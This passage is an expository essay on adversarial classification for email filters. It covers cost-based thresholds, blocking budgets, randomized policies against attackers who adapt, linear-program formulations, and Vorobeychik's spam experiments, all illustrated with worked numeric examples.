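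The defender's best choice may also stay the same across a wide range of base rates. When V is 200 G, the middle threshold is the best of the filter's settings at any base rate between about 1 in 4,200 and 1 in 46. Provost and Fawcett recommended checking whether one choice stays best when costs are uncertain, too. In their example, there are five negative cases for every positive one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a missed case costs $200 to $250. The required slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2, and one classifier is best across that whole range.

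Cárdenas and colleagues were more cautious. They let the base rate vary within an interval and chose the operating point with the lowest expected cost in the worst case, which is usually the highest base rate. This makes sense if attackers control how often they attack. If the base rate is merely unknown, this approach can sacrifice expected utility to protect against an unlikely case.

The defender also has to correct p(x) if the classifier learned from data with a different base rate. Elkan proved a formula for doing this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). If b is the old base rate and b′ the new one:

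new odds = old odds × [ b′ / (1 − b′) ] / [ b / (1 − b) ]

Suppose half the messages in the training data were attacks, and the classifier gives a message a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If the actual base rate of attacks is 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This is below a cut-off of 1/3, so the defender should accept the message, which she would have blocked without the correction. The formula assumes that attacks and benign messages each look the same as they did in the training data, and that only their proportions have changed.

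### When the defender can block only so many inputs

Vorobeychik also gave a policy for static attackers when the defender has a limited budget for blocking. The defender ranks the inputs by p(x), drops those below the cut-off from the list, and blocks from the top until the budget runs out. If she can block only one of the three messages in the example, she blocks a and accepts b and c, and her utility falls from 0.85 to 0.65.

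Ranking by p(x) is reliable only if G and V are the same for every input, a condition that Vorobeychik didn't state. In general, the amount that blocking x adds to utility is:

s(x) = p(x) · V(x) − (1 − p(x)) · G(x)

If the filter blocks one input and accepts another with a higher s(x), swapping them raises utility without using more of the budget. The defender should therefore block the inputs with the highest positive s(x). When G and V are the same for all inputs, s(x) is p(x) · (G + V) − G, which rises with p(x), so ranking by s(x) gives the same order as ranking by p(x).

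If an attack with b caused a loss of 50 instead of 2, blocking b would add 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 1 = 19.4, while blocking a would still add 1.4. With a budget of one, the defender should then block b, for a utility of −0.55. Ranking by p(x) would make her block a instead, for a utility of −18.55.

The ranking can fail even if V/G is the same for every message, because the order of priority also depends on the size of V and G. If b has G = 10 and V = 20, its cut-off, which depends only on the ratio, is still 1/3, but blocking it adds 2, more than blocking a does.

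Mail arrives throughout the week, so the company cannot rank all of it before acting on Monday's messages. It can use past mail to estimate the level λ that s(x) must reach for the expected number of blocked messages to fit the budget. If G and V are the same for every message, the cut-off on p(x) rises from G / (G + V) to (G + λ) / (G + V). A company that pays λ per inspection instead of having a fixed team should use the same cut-off.

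Suppose the analysts at the company with the fake invoices can inspect only 2,000 blocked messages a week. The company needs the low threshold, but that blocks about 5,100. The middle threshold blocks about 1,100, which would leave the analysts with spare time. Provost and Fawcett proved that a defender can reach any point on the line between two operating points by choosing between them at random for each message. Here the defender would apply the low threshold to about 23% of messages and the middle threshold to the rest. Her utility would be about −22,000 euros a week, compared with −30,000 at the middle threshold alone and 5,000 at the low threshold without the inspection limit. Each further inspection would be worth about 9 euros. Random choice helps in this case, even though the attackers are static, because the limit falls between the numbers of messages that the two thresholds block.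 If the filter gave every message its own score, she could rank the messages and would not need to choose at random.

Cárdenas and colleagues suggested that operators with too many alarms should raise the assumed cost of a false alarm, which moves the operating point to the left. If there are still too many alarms, the operator eventually raises the cost so far that the best choice is to ignore the detector. They concluded that the operator must then hire more staff or buy a better detector.

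Treating the staff shortage as a budget gives a different answer. Suppose the mail filter's high threshold is the strictest available, V is 10 G, and the analysts can inspect only 90 of the 180 messages the filter blocks each week. If they inspect a random half and release the rest, they stop 40 attacks on average and hold up 50 benign messages, a net gain of 350 G over having no filter.

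## The best policy when attackers change their inputs to get through

The threshold policy for messages a, b and c works only if attackers keep sending what they sent before. An adaptive attacker who prefers a will compare it with the other messages he could send, considering how likely the filter is to accept each one and how well the attack would work with it. A fraudster who replaces a fake invoice with a vague request for payment may get past the filter more often, but fewer people will pay him.

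Vorobeychik represents this lost effect with a substitution factor, Q(x,x′), the share of an attack's value that survives when an attacker who prefers x sends x′ instead:

Q(x,x′) = e^(−δ · d(x,x′))

Here d(x,x′) is the distance between the two inputs, such as the number of features that differ, and δ sets how quickly the attack loses value. If δ is 0.69, each changed feature halves the value, so an attack with three changes keeps an eighth of it.

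The filter accepts x′ with probability 1 − q(x′), so sending it has an expected value of V(x) · Q(x,x′) · (1 − q(x′)). The attacker picks the input for which this is highest, and the defender's expected loss is:

v_A(x;q) = max over x′ of V(x) · Q(x,x′) · (1 − q(x′))

The maximum includes x itself, for which Q is 1, so an adaptive attacker always does at least as well as a static one. In the earlier example, an attack cost 40 euros as a ZIP file and 30 euros as a PDF, so Q was 0.75. If the filter accepts every PDF, an adaptive attacker will keep sending ZIP files only if the filter accepts more than 75% of them.

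When δ is 0, every disguise works as well as the original, and all attackers send whatever the filter accepts most often. If they are all adaptive, the defender gains nothing by treating inputs differently and should either accept everything or block everything. When δ is very large, any change ruins the attack, so attackers keep sending x and v_A(x;q) becomes V(x) · (1 − q(x)), the loss from a static attacker. Vorobeychik therefore treats static attackers as the special case in which δ is infinite.

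### What past attacks reveal

The formula depends on which input each attacker prefers, but the defender can observe only what attackers sent. Vorobeychik assumes that attackers sent the inputs they preferred, an idea economists call revealed preference. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call a past attack an "ideal" instance, meaning the one its sender would use if the classifier did not mark it as malicious. They also treat each past attack as coming from a separate attacker with his own aim. A pill advertiser and an invoice fraudster start from different messages, so they change them in different ways to get past the same filter.

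Records of past attacks can mislead a defender who was already blocking ZIP files, because attackers would have sent her PDFs instead. If she started accepting ZIP files, each attack would cost her 40 euros instead of the 30 in her records.

### The policy as a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear function of some variables, subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve one. The defender's utility isn't linear because of the maximum in v_A(x;q). Vorobeychik's formulation becomes a linear program if we make v_A(x) a separate variable for each x:

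Maximize Σ over x of [ (1 − q(x)) · G(x) · (1 − p(x)) − p(x) · (P_S · V(x) · (1 − q(x)) + P_A · v_A(x)) ]

subject to:

- v_A(x) ≥ V(x) · Q(x,x′) · (1 − q(x′)) for every pair (x,x′)
- 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x
- Σ q(x) ≤ c · |X|, if there is a blocking budget

Here |X| is the number of inputs and c is the share of them that the defender can block.

Suppose an attacker has three options, worth 0.5, 1 and 2. The constraints require v_A(x) to be at least as large as each of these values, so it must be at least 2. A value of 7 would also satisfy them, but the objective subtracts v_A(x), so 7 would score worse than 2. At the best solution, v_A(x) therefore equals the value of the attacker's best option. The only exceptions are inputs for which p(x) · P_A is zero, because v_A(x) doesn't affect the score there.

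This works because the defender loses what the attacker gains. If a higher v_A(x) raised the defender's score, the program would have no solution, since the constraints set no upper limit on v_A(x).

With n inputs, there are 2n variables and n² pairwise constraints, so 1,000 messages need a million of these constraints. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* therefore adds constraints a few at a time.

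### Three messages and adaptive attackers

Messages a, b and c have attack probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, with G = 1 and V = 2 for each. Suppose all attackers are adaptive, the messages lie one step apart on a line in that order, and each step halves an attack's value. The acceptance probability is r(x) = 1 − q(x). The table shows the value each attacker can expect from each message.

| Attacker prefers | Sends a | Sends b | Sends c |
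|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 · r(a) | 1 · r(b) | 0.5 · r(c) |
| b | 1 · r(a) | 2 · r(b) | 1 · r(c) |
| c | 0.5 · r(a) | 1 · r(b) | 2 · r(c) |

The old threshold policy blocks a and b and accepts c, so every attacker sends c. Sending c is worth 0.5 to attackers who prefer a, 1 to those who prefer b and 2 to those who prefer c. The policy's utility falls from 0.85 against static attackers to 0.05 against attackers who change their inputs.

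No other policy that always blocks or always accepts each message does better. Blocking everything gives a utility of 0, accepting b and c gives −0.15, and accepting all three gives −0.75. The remaining four policies do even worse.

The defender can do much better by accepting a with probability 0.25, b with probability 0.5 and c always. The table shows every term for this policy, the threshold policy, and the best policy when total blocking can't exceed 1.

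| | Threshold policy | Best policy | Best policy with a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a, b, c | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
| Benign value from a: 0.2 · r(a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Benign value from b: 0.6 · r(b) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| Benign value from c: 0.95 · r(c) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| Loss from attackers who prefer a: 0.8 · v_A(a) | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533 |
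| Loss from attackers who prefer b: 0.4 · v_A(b) | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 1.333 = 0.533 |
| Loss from attackers who prefer c: 0.05 · v_A(c) | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.100 |
| Utility | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The threshold policy and the best policy both lose 0.90 to attacks. The best policy's improvement of 0.35 comes entirely from accepting benign messages that the threshold policy blocks for no benefit.

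### Why partial blocking is best

Once the filter accepts c, an attacker who prefers b can get 1 by sending c. If the filter accepts b half the time, sending b also gives him 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is no better. At that acceptance rate, an attacker who prefers a can get 0.5 by sending either b or c. Blocking b completely therefore prevents no more losses than accepting it half the time, and the defender loses the benign traffic in b.

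If the filter accepts b more than half the time, attackers who prefer a or b will start sending b. Until r(b) reaches 0.5, each increase of 0.01 adds 0.006 to utility. Above 0.5, each increase of 0.01 still adds 0.006 in benign value, but loses 0.008 to attackers who prefer a and another 0.008 to those who prefer b. Utility is therefore highest at r(b) = 0.5. Against static attackers, utility was a straight line in q(b), so the best value was always at one end.

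No policy gives the defender a utility above 0.40. Suppose that, among attackers who prefer a, one in eight sends it unchanged and the rest send c. Among those who prefer b, three in four send it unchanged and the rest send c. Those who prefer c send c. Accepting a then brings in 0.2 of benign value and loses 0.8 × 1/8 × 2 = 0.2, and accepting b brings in 0.6 and loses 0.4 × 3/4 × 2 = 0.6, so neither changes the defender's utility. Accepting c brings in 0.95 and loses 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three kinds of attacker, which leaves 0.40. The defender therefore can't get more than 0.40 against these attackers, and attackers who choose their best option under her policy do at least as much harm.

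In general, the defender should accept each input as often as she can without giving any attacker a better option than he already has. If all attackers are adaptive and there is no budget, the highest acceptance probability that adds no loss is:

r(x′) = the smaller of 1 and the lowest value, over all x, of v_A(x) / (V(x) · Q(x,x′))

For b, the limit from attackers who prefer a is 0.5 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the limit from attackers who prefer b is 1/2 = 0.5. For a, the lowest limit is 0.5/2 = 0.25. With the exponential formula, Q is never zero, so if the filter accepts anything, every attacker can already expect some gain. The defender can then accept each remaining input at least occasionally without adding to her losses. Blocking an input completely is therefore wasteful unless the input has no benign value.

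Lisý and colleagues found a similar advantage in choosing a detection threshold at random, because it forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks. Both results depend on how many times the attacker can try, because an attacker who can keep sending b will eventually get it through.

### When some attackers are static

A static attacker who sends b gains from every increase in r(b), whether or not c is open. Partial blocking is therefore less attractive when some attackers are static. The best policy for the three messages depends on the share of adaptive attackers, P_A:

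| Share of adaptive attackers | Best acceptance of a, b, c | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0, 0, 1 | 0.85 − 0.8 · P_A |
| 25% to 87.5% | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.75 − 0.4 · P_A |
| Above 87.5% | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.40 |

The defender should start accepting b long before she starts accepting a, because a message with features b is more often benign. In the last row, the utility doesn't depend on P_A, because no attacker can gain by sending a message other than the one he prefers. Adaptive attackers therefore have no advantage over static ones under that policy.

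The company with the ZIP filter should keep blocking all ZIP files because of its static attackers. If it accepted 75% of ZIP files, its adaptive attackers would gain nothing, and it would receive 7.5 more legitimate ZIP files on average, worth 7.50 euros. But half of its 100 attackers are static and would send ZIP files anyway, costing the company 50 × 40 × 0.75 = 1,500 euros.

### When the defender can block only so much

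When attackers adapt, the defender's best policy for the three messages is to block them with probabilities 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.25. If the total can't exceed 1, the defender has to lower the first two probabilities by a combined 0.25.

The defender loses least by raising both acceptance probabilities together. Sending b is worth half as much as sending a to an attacker who prefers a. Raising r(b) by 0.02 therefore increases what these attackers gain from sending b, and she can then raise r(a) by 0.01 without increasing their gain any further. Adding 1/6 to r(b) and 1/12 to r(a) uses up the 0.25 and gives acceptance probabilities of 2/3 for b and 1/3 for a.

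The defender's utility falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so the lost 0.25 of blocking was worth 0.15, or 0.6 per message. Attackers who prefer a now do equally well by sending a or b, and worse by sending c. Those who prefer b send it unchanged.

Under the same budget, the policy for static attackers blocks a and accepts b and c. Its utility against adaptive attackers is −0.15, so the defender would do better to close the service. Spreading the same amount of blocking over a and b makes the service worth keeping open.

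### When disguises are cheap

The results so far assume that each step halves the value of an attack. The table shows the results when an attack keeps a different share, k, of its value after each step, all attackers are adaptive, and there is no budget.

| k | Utility of the threshold policy | Best acceptance of a, b, c | Best utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.06, 0.25, 1 | 0.71 |
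| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | −0.65 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.55 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

As disguises get easier, the best policy becomes more permissive toward a and b because blocking them does less good. When k passes about 0.71, attackers can do so much damage through c that the defender should block everything. Under the threshold policy, the defender should block everything once k passes about 0.52. Between these two values, the service is worth running with partial blocking but would lose money without it.

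The example also depends on the exponential formula, which lets every attacker use every disguise with some penalty. Suppose attackers who prefer a couldn't turn it into c, because the attack needs an attachment and c has none. If everything else stays the same, the best policy is to block a and b completely, which gives a utility of 0.45. Accepting b even occasionally would give those attackers a way in they otherwise lack, and they would do more harm than the benign traffic is worth.

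Other models do have such a limit. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker has a maximum cost, and he sends his original message if no disguise within that cost gets past the filter. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a common approach to robust learning that minimizes a sum of maxima, much like the adaptive losses here. Each maximum is the worst loss on a training example from any change whose cost is below a fixed limit. Vorobeychik tested his policy on spam against attackers whose attacks lost value polynomially instead of exponentially, but polynomial decay never reaches zero either.

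### Does the attacker know the policy?

The model assumes that the attacker knows q(x) exactly. This is the worst case for the defender, because v_A(x;q) is the most that the attacker can expect from any message, and one who has to guess q(x) will do no better. If p, V and Q are correct, the defender's expected utility in the example is therefore at least 0.40, whatever the attackers know.

Random decisions make a filter harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li considered a defender who chooses at random between two classifiers for each input. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and she uses each half the time, an attacker's best copy will mispredict 5% of her decisions, however much data he has. In their spam experiments, this advantage shrank when the defender had more training data, because the two classifiers became more alike.

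The model requires only that the attacker know q(b), not that he predict each decision. If he sends b a hundred times from different accounts and 50 copies arrive, he knows that q(b) is about 0.5.

People may be much worse at evading filters than the attacker in the model. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, objected that earlier models of evasion had no basis in how spammers behave. They recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to edit spam and phishing emails. Participants had 20 attempts per email to get a version past a naive Bayes filter that they couldn't see. A blocked version scored 0, and an accepted one scored 100 · e^(−1.5 · distance from the original). Participants earned more money for higher scores, so they faced the same tradeoff as Vorobeychik's attacker.

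The filter blocked 77% of the attempts when it was consistent. In another version of the task, the researchers reversed each of the filter's decisions with a probability of 10%, and the share of blocked attempts rose to 82%. The reversals alone would have lowered the share to about 72%, since most of them would have let a blocked email through. If the 82% includes the reversals, the filter's own decisions would have blocked about 90% of the attempts. Average scores, on a scale from 10 to 100, were 26.9 with the consistent filter and 20.3 with the reversals.

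The participants were not spammers, who can practice for longer and send far more than 20 messages. The researchers also chose the exponential score themselves, so the experiment can't show whether real scams lose their effect at that rate. Still, the experiment suggests that v_A overstates the losses from attackers who are new to a filter.

### Does the attacker want what hurts the defender most?

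The model uses V(x) · Q(x,x′) for both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, so the attacker always picks the disguise that hurts the defender most, even though the model as a whole isn't zero-sum.

A real attacker may not choose the input that hurts the defender most. Suppose attackers who prefer b can still get half their usual gain by sending c, perhaps because someone pays them for each delivered message. The company's staff recognize these messages easily, so each causes the defender a loss of only 0.2 instead of 1. She would like these attackers to send c, and they will as long as the filter accepts b less than half the time. A linear program that uses her losses has a built-in assumption that they will switch to b as soon as it hurts her more, which happens when r(b) exceeds 0.1. The resulting filter accepts b only 10% of the time and gives up about 0.24 of benign value she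 could have kept.

The defender's losses can't be higher than such a program predicts, because it already assumes the attacker makes the choice that is worst for her, but the program errs by blocking too much. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, called zero-sum models of evasion overly conservative for this kind of reason. Dritsoula (2017) similarly argued that the worst-case assumption leads to worse performance in research on poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

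The alternative is to give the attacker his own objective. The constraints on v_A(x) are then no longer enough, because he may not choose the disguise that maximizes the defender's loss. She has to work out which disguise he will choose and then find the loss it causes her. Li and Vorobeychik did this in training classifiers. They added a yes-or-no variable for each combination of attacker and disguise, with exactly one "yes" per attacker. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, which is usually much harder to solve than a linear one. They reduced its size by grouping similar attackers into 100 clusters.

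### What simple distance misses

Many models measure how hard it is to disguise an attack by counting the features the attacker changes, sometimes giving more weight to important ones. Li and Vorobeychik argued in 2014 that this overlooks feature cross-substitution, in which an attacker replaces a feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or replace the letter "o" with a zero. A malicious script can copy a file with either of two Unix commands.

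If a filter has a feature for each word, replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features, because one word disappears and another appears. If each change halves an attack's value, Q is 1/4, even though the message means the same thing. Five such replacements would give a Q of about 0.001. Li and Vorobeychik proposed grouping equivalent features and applying no penalty to replacements within a group, which makes Q equal to 1 in both cases.

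This can change the best policy. Suppose that b and c in the example differ only by such a replacement, so attackers can turn b into c and keep its full value, or turn a into c and keep half. The defender doesn't know this and accepts the three messages with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Attackers who prefer a now get 1 from sending c, and those who prefer b get 2. Her losses rise from 0.90 to 1.70, and her utility is −0.40 instead of the 0.40 she expected. Her best policy, if she had known about the replacement, would have been to block everything.

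Li and Vorobeychik tested the idea on email from the energy company Enron, using simulated attackers who could replace words with others that differed by a few letters. Getting past the filter took much less effort than simple distance implied, and the gap grew as the groups of equivalent words got larger. An attacker who can make only a limited effort can therefore evade the filter much more often than a defender who relies on simple distance would expect. In the 2018 paper, classifiers also made more errors as the groups grew.

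The simulations show that substitution would benefit attackers, but not that people do it. The experiment by Ke and colleagues offers some evidence on whether they do. In half of the tasks, chosen at random, the score didn't penalize substitutions. With the consistent filter, scores averaged 30.1 in these tasks and 24.0 in the others. With the random reversals, the difference was only 3% and could easily have been due to chance.

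Character substitutions made up more than 45% of the participants' edits, while synonyms made up less than 3%. Some of these substitutions were probably accidental, because many short words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-letter substitutions produced strings that aren't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. A defender who builds groups of equivalent words from a thesaurus would miss most of these substitutions.

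Filters that examine only a few words are especially vulnerable. Designers often remove less informative words to stop a classifier from learning accidental patterns in its training data. If the filter keeps "money" but drops "cash", a spammer can write "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on Enron email, varying the number of words the classifiers examined from 5 to 1,000. The number of words that gave the lowest error rate was larger with simulated attackers than without them. Ke and colleagues also found that their participants had more trouble with emails in which the filter examined a larger share of the words.

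One remedy is to replace each group of equivalent words with a single feature that records whether any of them appears. Li and Vorobeychik found that this often beat two versions of an existing game-theoretic method on Enron email, but did relatively poorly on the linguistics mailing list that Dalvi and colleagues used. Merging words can discard useful information, since "cash" and "money" may not be equally common in legitimate mail.

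In Vorobeychik's model, the defender can still estimate p(x) from the separate features and use the groups only to calculate Q(x,x′). This doesn't make the linear program harder to solve, because Q(x,x′) is a fixed number for each pair of inputs.

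## Computing the policy for large input spaces, and the spam experiments

The linear program for adaptive attackers is easy to solve for three messages, but its size grows exponentially with the number of features. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2^n possible inputs, so the program has twice that many variables and about 4^n pairwise constraints.

| Features | Possible inputs | Variables | Pairwise constraints |
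|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 2.15 billion | 1.15 × 10^18 |

Ordinary software can handle ten features. With 30, a computer reading a billion constraints a second would take more than 36 years to read them all once. Even 30 features is very few for a mail filter; Li and colleagues used 2,000 in some of their tests on Enron email.

Solving the program for only a sample of messages keeps it small but ignores all other messages. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* instead represents q(x) with fewer variables and uses only the constraints found to affect the solution.

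### Writing the policy as a sum of parity functions

For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S(x) is +1 if message x has an even number of the features in S and −1 if it has an odd number. For the empty set, the value is always +1.

Suppose a filter looks at three features: whether a message has a link (L), whether it has an attachment (A), and whether the sender is new (N). The filter blocks attachments from new senders with probability 0.8, and a link adds 0.1 to the blocking probability of any message. This policy is a weighted sum of five parity functions:

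q(x) = 0.25 − 0.05 · χ_L − 0.2 · χ_A − 0.2 · χ_N + 0.2 · χ_AN

| Link | Attachment | New sender | χ_L | χ_A | χ_N | χ_AN | q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | No | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| No | No | Yes | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
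| No | Yes | Yes | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.9 |

The weight of each parity function is the average of q(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs. For the parity function on attachment and new sender, the eight products add up to 1.6, so the weight is 1.6 / 8 = 0.2.

Three features give eight possible sets, and the other three parity functions have a weight of zero here. In general, n features give 2^n parity functions, and a sum of all of them can represent any policy exactly. The method therefore saves variables only if most of the weights are zero or small enough to ignore. Dropping the link term from the example changes q(x) by 0.05 for every message, which may be acceptable. But dropping the last term would make q(x) −0.2 for a message with none of the features, and a probability can't be negative.

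With 30 features, a filter that used only parity functions of up to two features would have 466 weights instead of more than a billion separate values of q(x). The functions can also be chosen in other ways, and the 2015 paper introduces a method for estimating a compact set of them.

### Adding constraints only when they matter

An attacker would never use most of the possible disguises, so most of the pairwise constraints have no effect on the best policy. Constraint generation looks for the ones that do:

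1. Solve the linear program with only a few of the constraints.
2. Compute each attacker's best response to the resulting policy.
3. If the response is worth more to him than the value of v_A(x) in the solution, add the constraint for that pair of messages.
4. Solve the program again, and repeat until no attacker has such a response.

The three messages a, b and c illustrate this. Suppose the defender starts with only the constraints for attackers who send their preferred message, so the program treats all attackers as static. The solution blocks a and b, accepts c, and gives a utility of 0.85. In this solution, v_A is 0 for attackers who prefer a or b, but they can get 0.5 and 1 respectively by sending c. The defender adds the constraints for these two pairs and solves the program again. The new solution accepts a, b and c with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, for a utility of 0.40. No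 attacker can now get more than his v_A, so the defender has found the best policy using five of the nine pairwise constraints.

Each round also bounds how much better the defender could do. Leaving out constraints cannot lower the program's score, so that score is an upper limit on the best possible utility. The lower limit is the current policy's utility against the attackers' true best responses. After the first round, the best utility is between 0.05 and 0.85. After the second, both limits are 0.40. In a larger problem, she could stop once the gap was small enough.

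Computing the best responses can be difficult because an attacker with 30 features has a billion possible messages. Li and colleagues noted that the problem is NP-hard in many models of evasion, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their approximate search picks a feature at random, changes it in whichever way helps the attacker most, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. The search can stop at a disguise that no single change improves, even if a better one exists, so they ran it from many random starting points. In their experiments, the chance of missing the best disguise fell quickly as they added starting points.

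If the search misses the best disguise, the upper limit is still valid because the program is only missing a constraint. But the lower limit is no longer valid, since a real attacker may find the better disguise and do more harm than the defender calculated.

She can avoid this risk by using an approximate search first and an exact one at the end. Vorobeychik did this in a related problem, where the defender chooses which steps of a multi-stage network attack to block. A fast planning program found most of the attacks, and a slower exact method then checked that the attacker had no better attack. The final policy is still optimal because every constraint the fast program finds is valid, even if it does not come from the attacker's best response.

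### What the compact policy loses

A defender who combines parity functions with constraint generation can add up utility over a sample of real mail while accounting for attackers who can send any possible message. Considering every possible message matters because a sum of parity functions assigns a blocking probability even to messages nobody has sent yet, and some of those probabilities may be poor.

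Suppose message a has a link and an attachment, b has only a link, and c has neither. The best policy blocks them with probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The defender can represent this exactly with three parity functions, one for the empty set and one for each feature. Each feature then adds a fixed amount to the blocking probability, 0.5 for the link and 0.25 for the attachment. The filter therefore blocks a fourth message, d, which has only an attachment, with probability 0.25. Attackers who prefer a could previously get only 0.5, but d is one step from a, so sending it is worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75 to them. The defender's utility falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

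A program that considered only a, b and c would miss this. Constraint generation finds d when it computes the best responses, and ends with a policy that always blocks a, accepts b and d half the time, and always accepts c. This policy has a utility of 0.35, the highest possible with three parity functions. With the fourth function, for the link and attachment together, the defender could block d half the time without changing how she treats the other messages, and her utility would be 0.40 again.

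If the best responses are exact, constraint generation can find the best policy for a given set of parity functions, but it can't determine how much utility the defender would gain from adding more functions. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* therefore describes its policies as near-optimal, and reports that extensive experiments support the approach.

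*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020), which addresses a similar problem, divides each feature into d steps, so six features with ten steps each give a million combinations. Adding constraints or variables gradually helps somewhat, but in general the program still grows exponentially. The paper also notes that a policy computed from one sample can exceed its false positive limit on another sample from the same source. A policy that uses the whole blocking budget on last month's mail may likewise need more analysts than the company has this month.

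The size of these programs was still a research problem in 2024. In *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, Penka (2024) investigated a method for classifiers with more than two classes that gradually adds variables instead of constraints. In some games, the best policies are simple enough to make such methods unnecessary. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Loiseau and Roussillon (2021) studied a game whose best policies can be described with a few parameters.

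### Retraining as an alternative

Li and Vorobeychik also used constraint generation to train classifiers that anticipate evasion. According to Li and colleagues, that method could handle only 10 to 30 features. This limit may not apply to the 2015 method, which solves a linear program instead of a mixed-integer one.

Their alternative is to retrain the classifier repeatedly. They train it on the original data, compute a disguise that gets each attack past it, add the disguised attacks to the training data, and train it again. They stop when there are no new disguises to add, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments. On Enron email with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as constraint generation and took much less time.

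Retraining also guarantees that minimizing the total training loss minimizes an upper limit on the loss from adaptive attackers. By the last round, the training data include every attacker's best response to the final classifier, along with the original attacks and the earlier disguises. Each of these adds a loss of zero or more, so the total is at least as high as the loss from the best responses alone. The guarantee fails if the defender deletes older attacks to keep the data balanced. In the earlier example, a filter retrained only on new mail stopped catching ZIP attacks, but this method would keep those attacks in the training data and add the PDFs.

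However, retraining solves only part of the defender's problem. It produces a classifier that always makes the same decision on a given message, and it ignores any blocking budget and differences in G(x) and V(x) between messages.

### The spam experiments

Vorobeychik tested his policy on email from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The mail dated from 2005 to 2008, and half of it was spam. He reported three experiments, using probabilities from naive Bayes:

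- He trained the classifier on mail from 2005 and tested the policy on mail from 2005 to 2008. It did 10% to 20% better than the baseline.
- He simulated an attacker who maximizes his own utility. In some cases, the policy did nearly 100% better than the alternatives.
- He gave the defender a wrong model of the attacker. An error of about 30% in its parameters had almost no effect. Neither did an attacker whose attacks lose value polynomially with distance, instead of exponentially.

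The first experiment is the most informative about real attackers because it used real spam. Some of the changes spammers made from 2006 to 2008 were presumably attempts to get past other filters. But none were responses to Vorobeychik's policy, and spam also changes for other reasons, such as new products to advertise. The experiment therefore shows that the policy performed better on three years of changing mail, but not how it would perform once spammers began to probe it.

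A gain of 10% to 20% is also hard to interpret. A collection of old emails doesn't record what a legitimate message was worth to its recipient or how much harm a spam message did, so Vorobeychik had to assume values for G and V, which the slides don't give. If the percentages refer to utility, they also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose all the benign traffic is worth 100 and a new policy raises utility from 80 to 90. That is a gain of 12.5%, but if the defender measures losses instead, as the shortfall from 100, they fall from 20 to 10, a reduction of 50%.

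The value of better detection also depends on the share of messages that are spam. At a company where 1 message in 1,000 is an attack, the same improvement would be worth much less unless each undetected attack caused far greater losses.

In the second experiment, the simulated attacker behaved as the policy assumed he would, so the policy had an advantage over methods designed for other attackers. The size of that advantage depends heavily on the chosen numbers. With the invented values for messages a, b and c, the best policy has a utility of 0.40 and the threshold policy has 0.05, a gain of 700%. But the experiment shows that the gain can also be large on real messages with estimated probabilities, if attackers behave as the model assumes.

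The third experiment addresses this condition. Its result is reassuring, but the example with three messages suggests that it may not hold elsewhere. In that example, δ is 0.69, so each step halves an attack's value. The table shows what happens if the defender's estimate of δ is off by 30% and all attackers are adaptive.

| Estimate of δ | Share of value the defender thinks survives each step | Acceptance of a, b, c | Actual utility |
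|---|---|---|---|
| 30% too high | 41% | 0.16, 0.41, 1 | 0.33 |
| Correct | 50% | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.40 |
| 30% too low | 62% | 0.38, 0.62, 1 | 0.20 |

If the estimate is too high, the defender blocks some benign mail unnecessarily. If it is too low, she thinks disguises are easier than they are and accepts a and b too often, which halves her utility. Both policies are still much better than the threshold policy.

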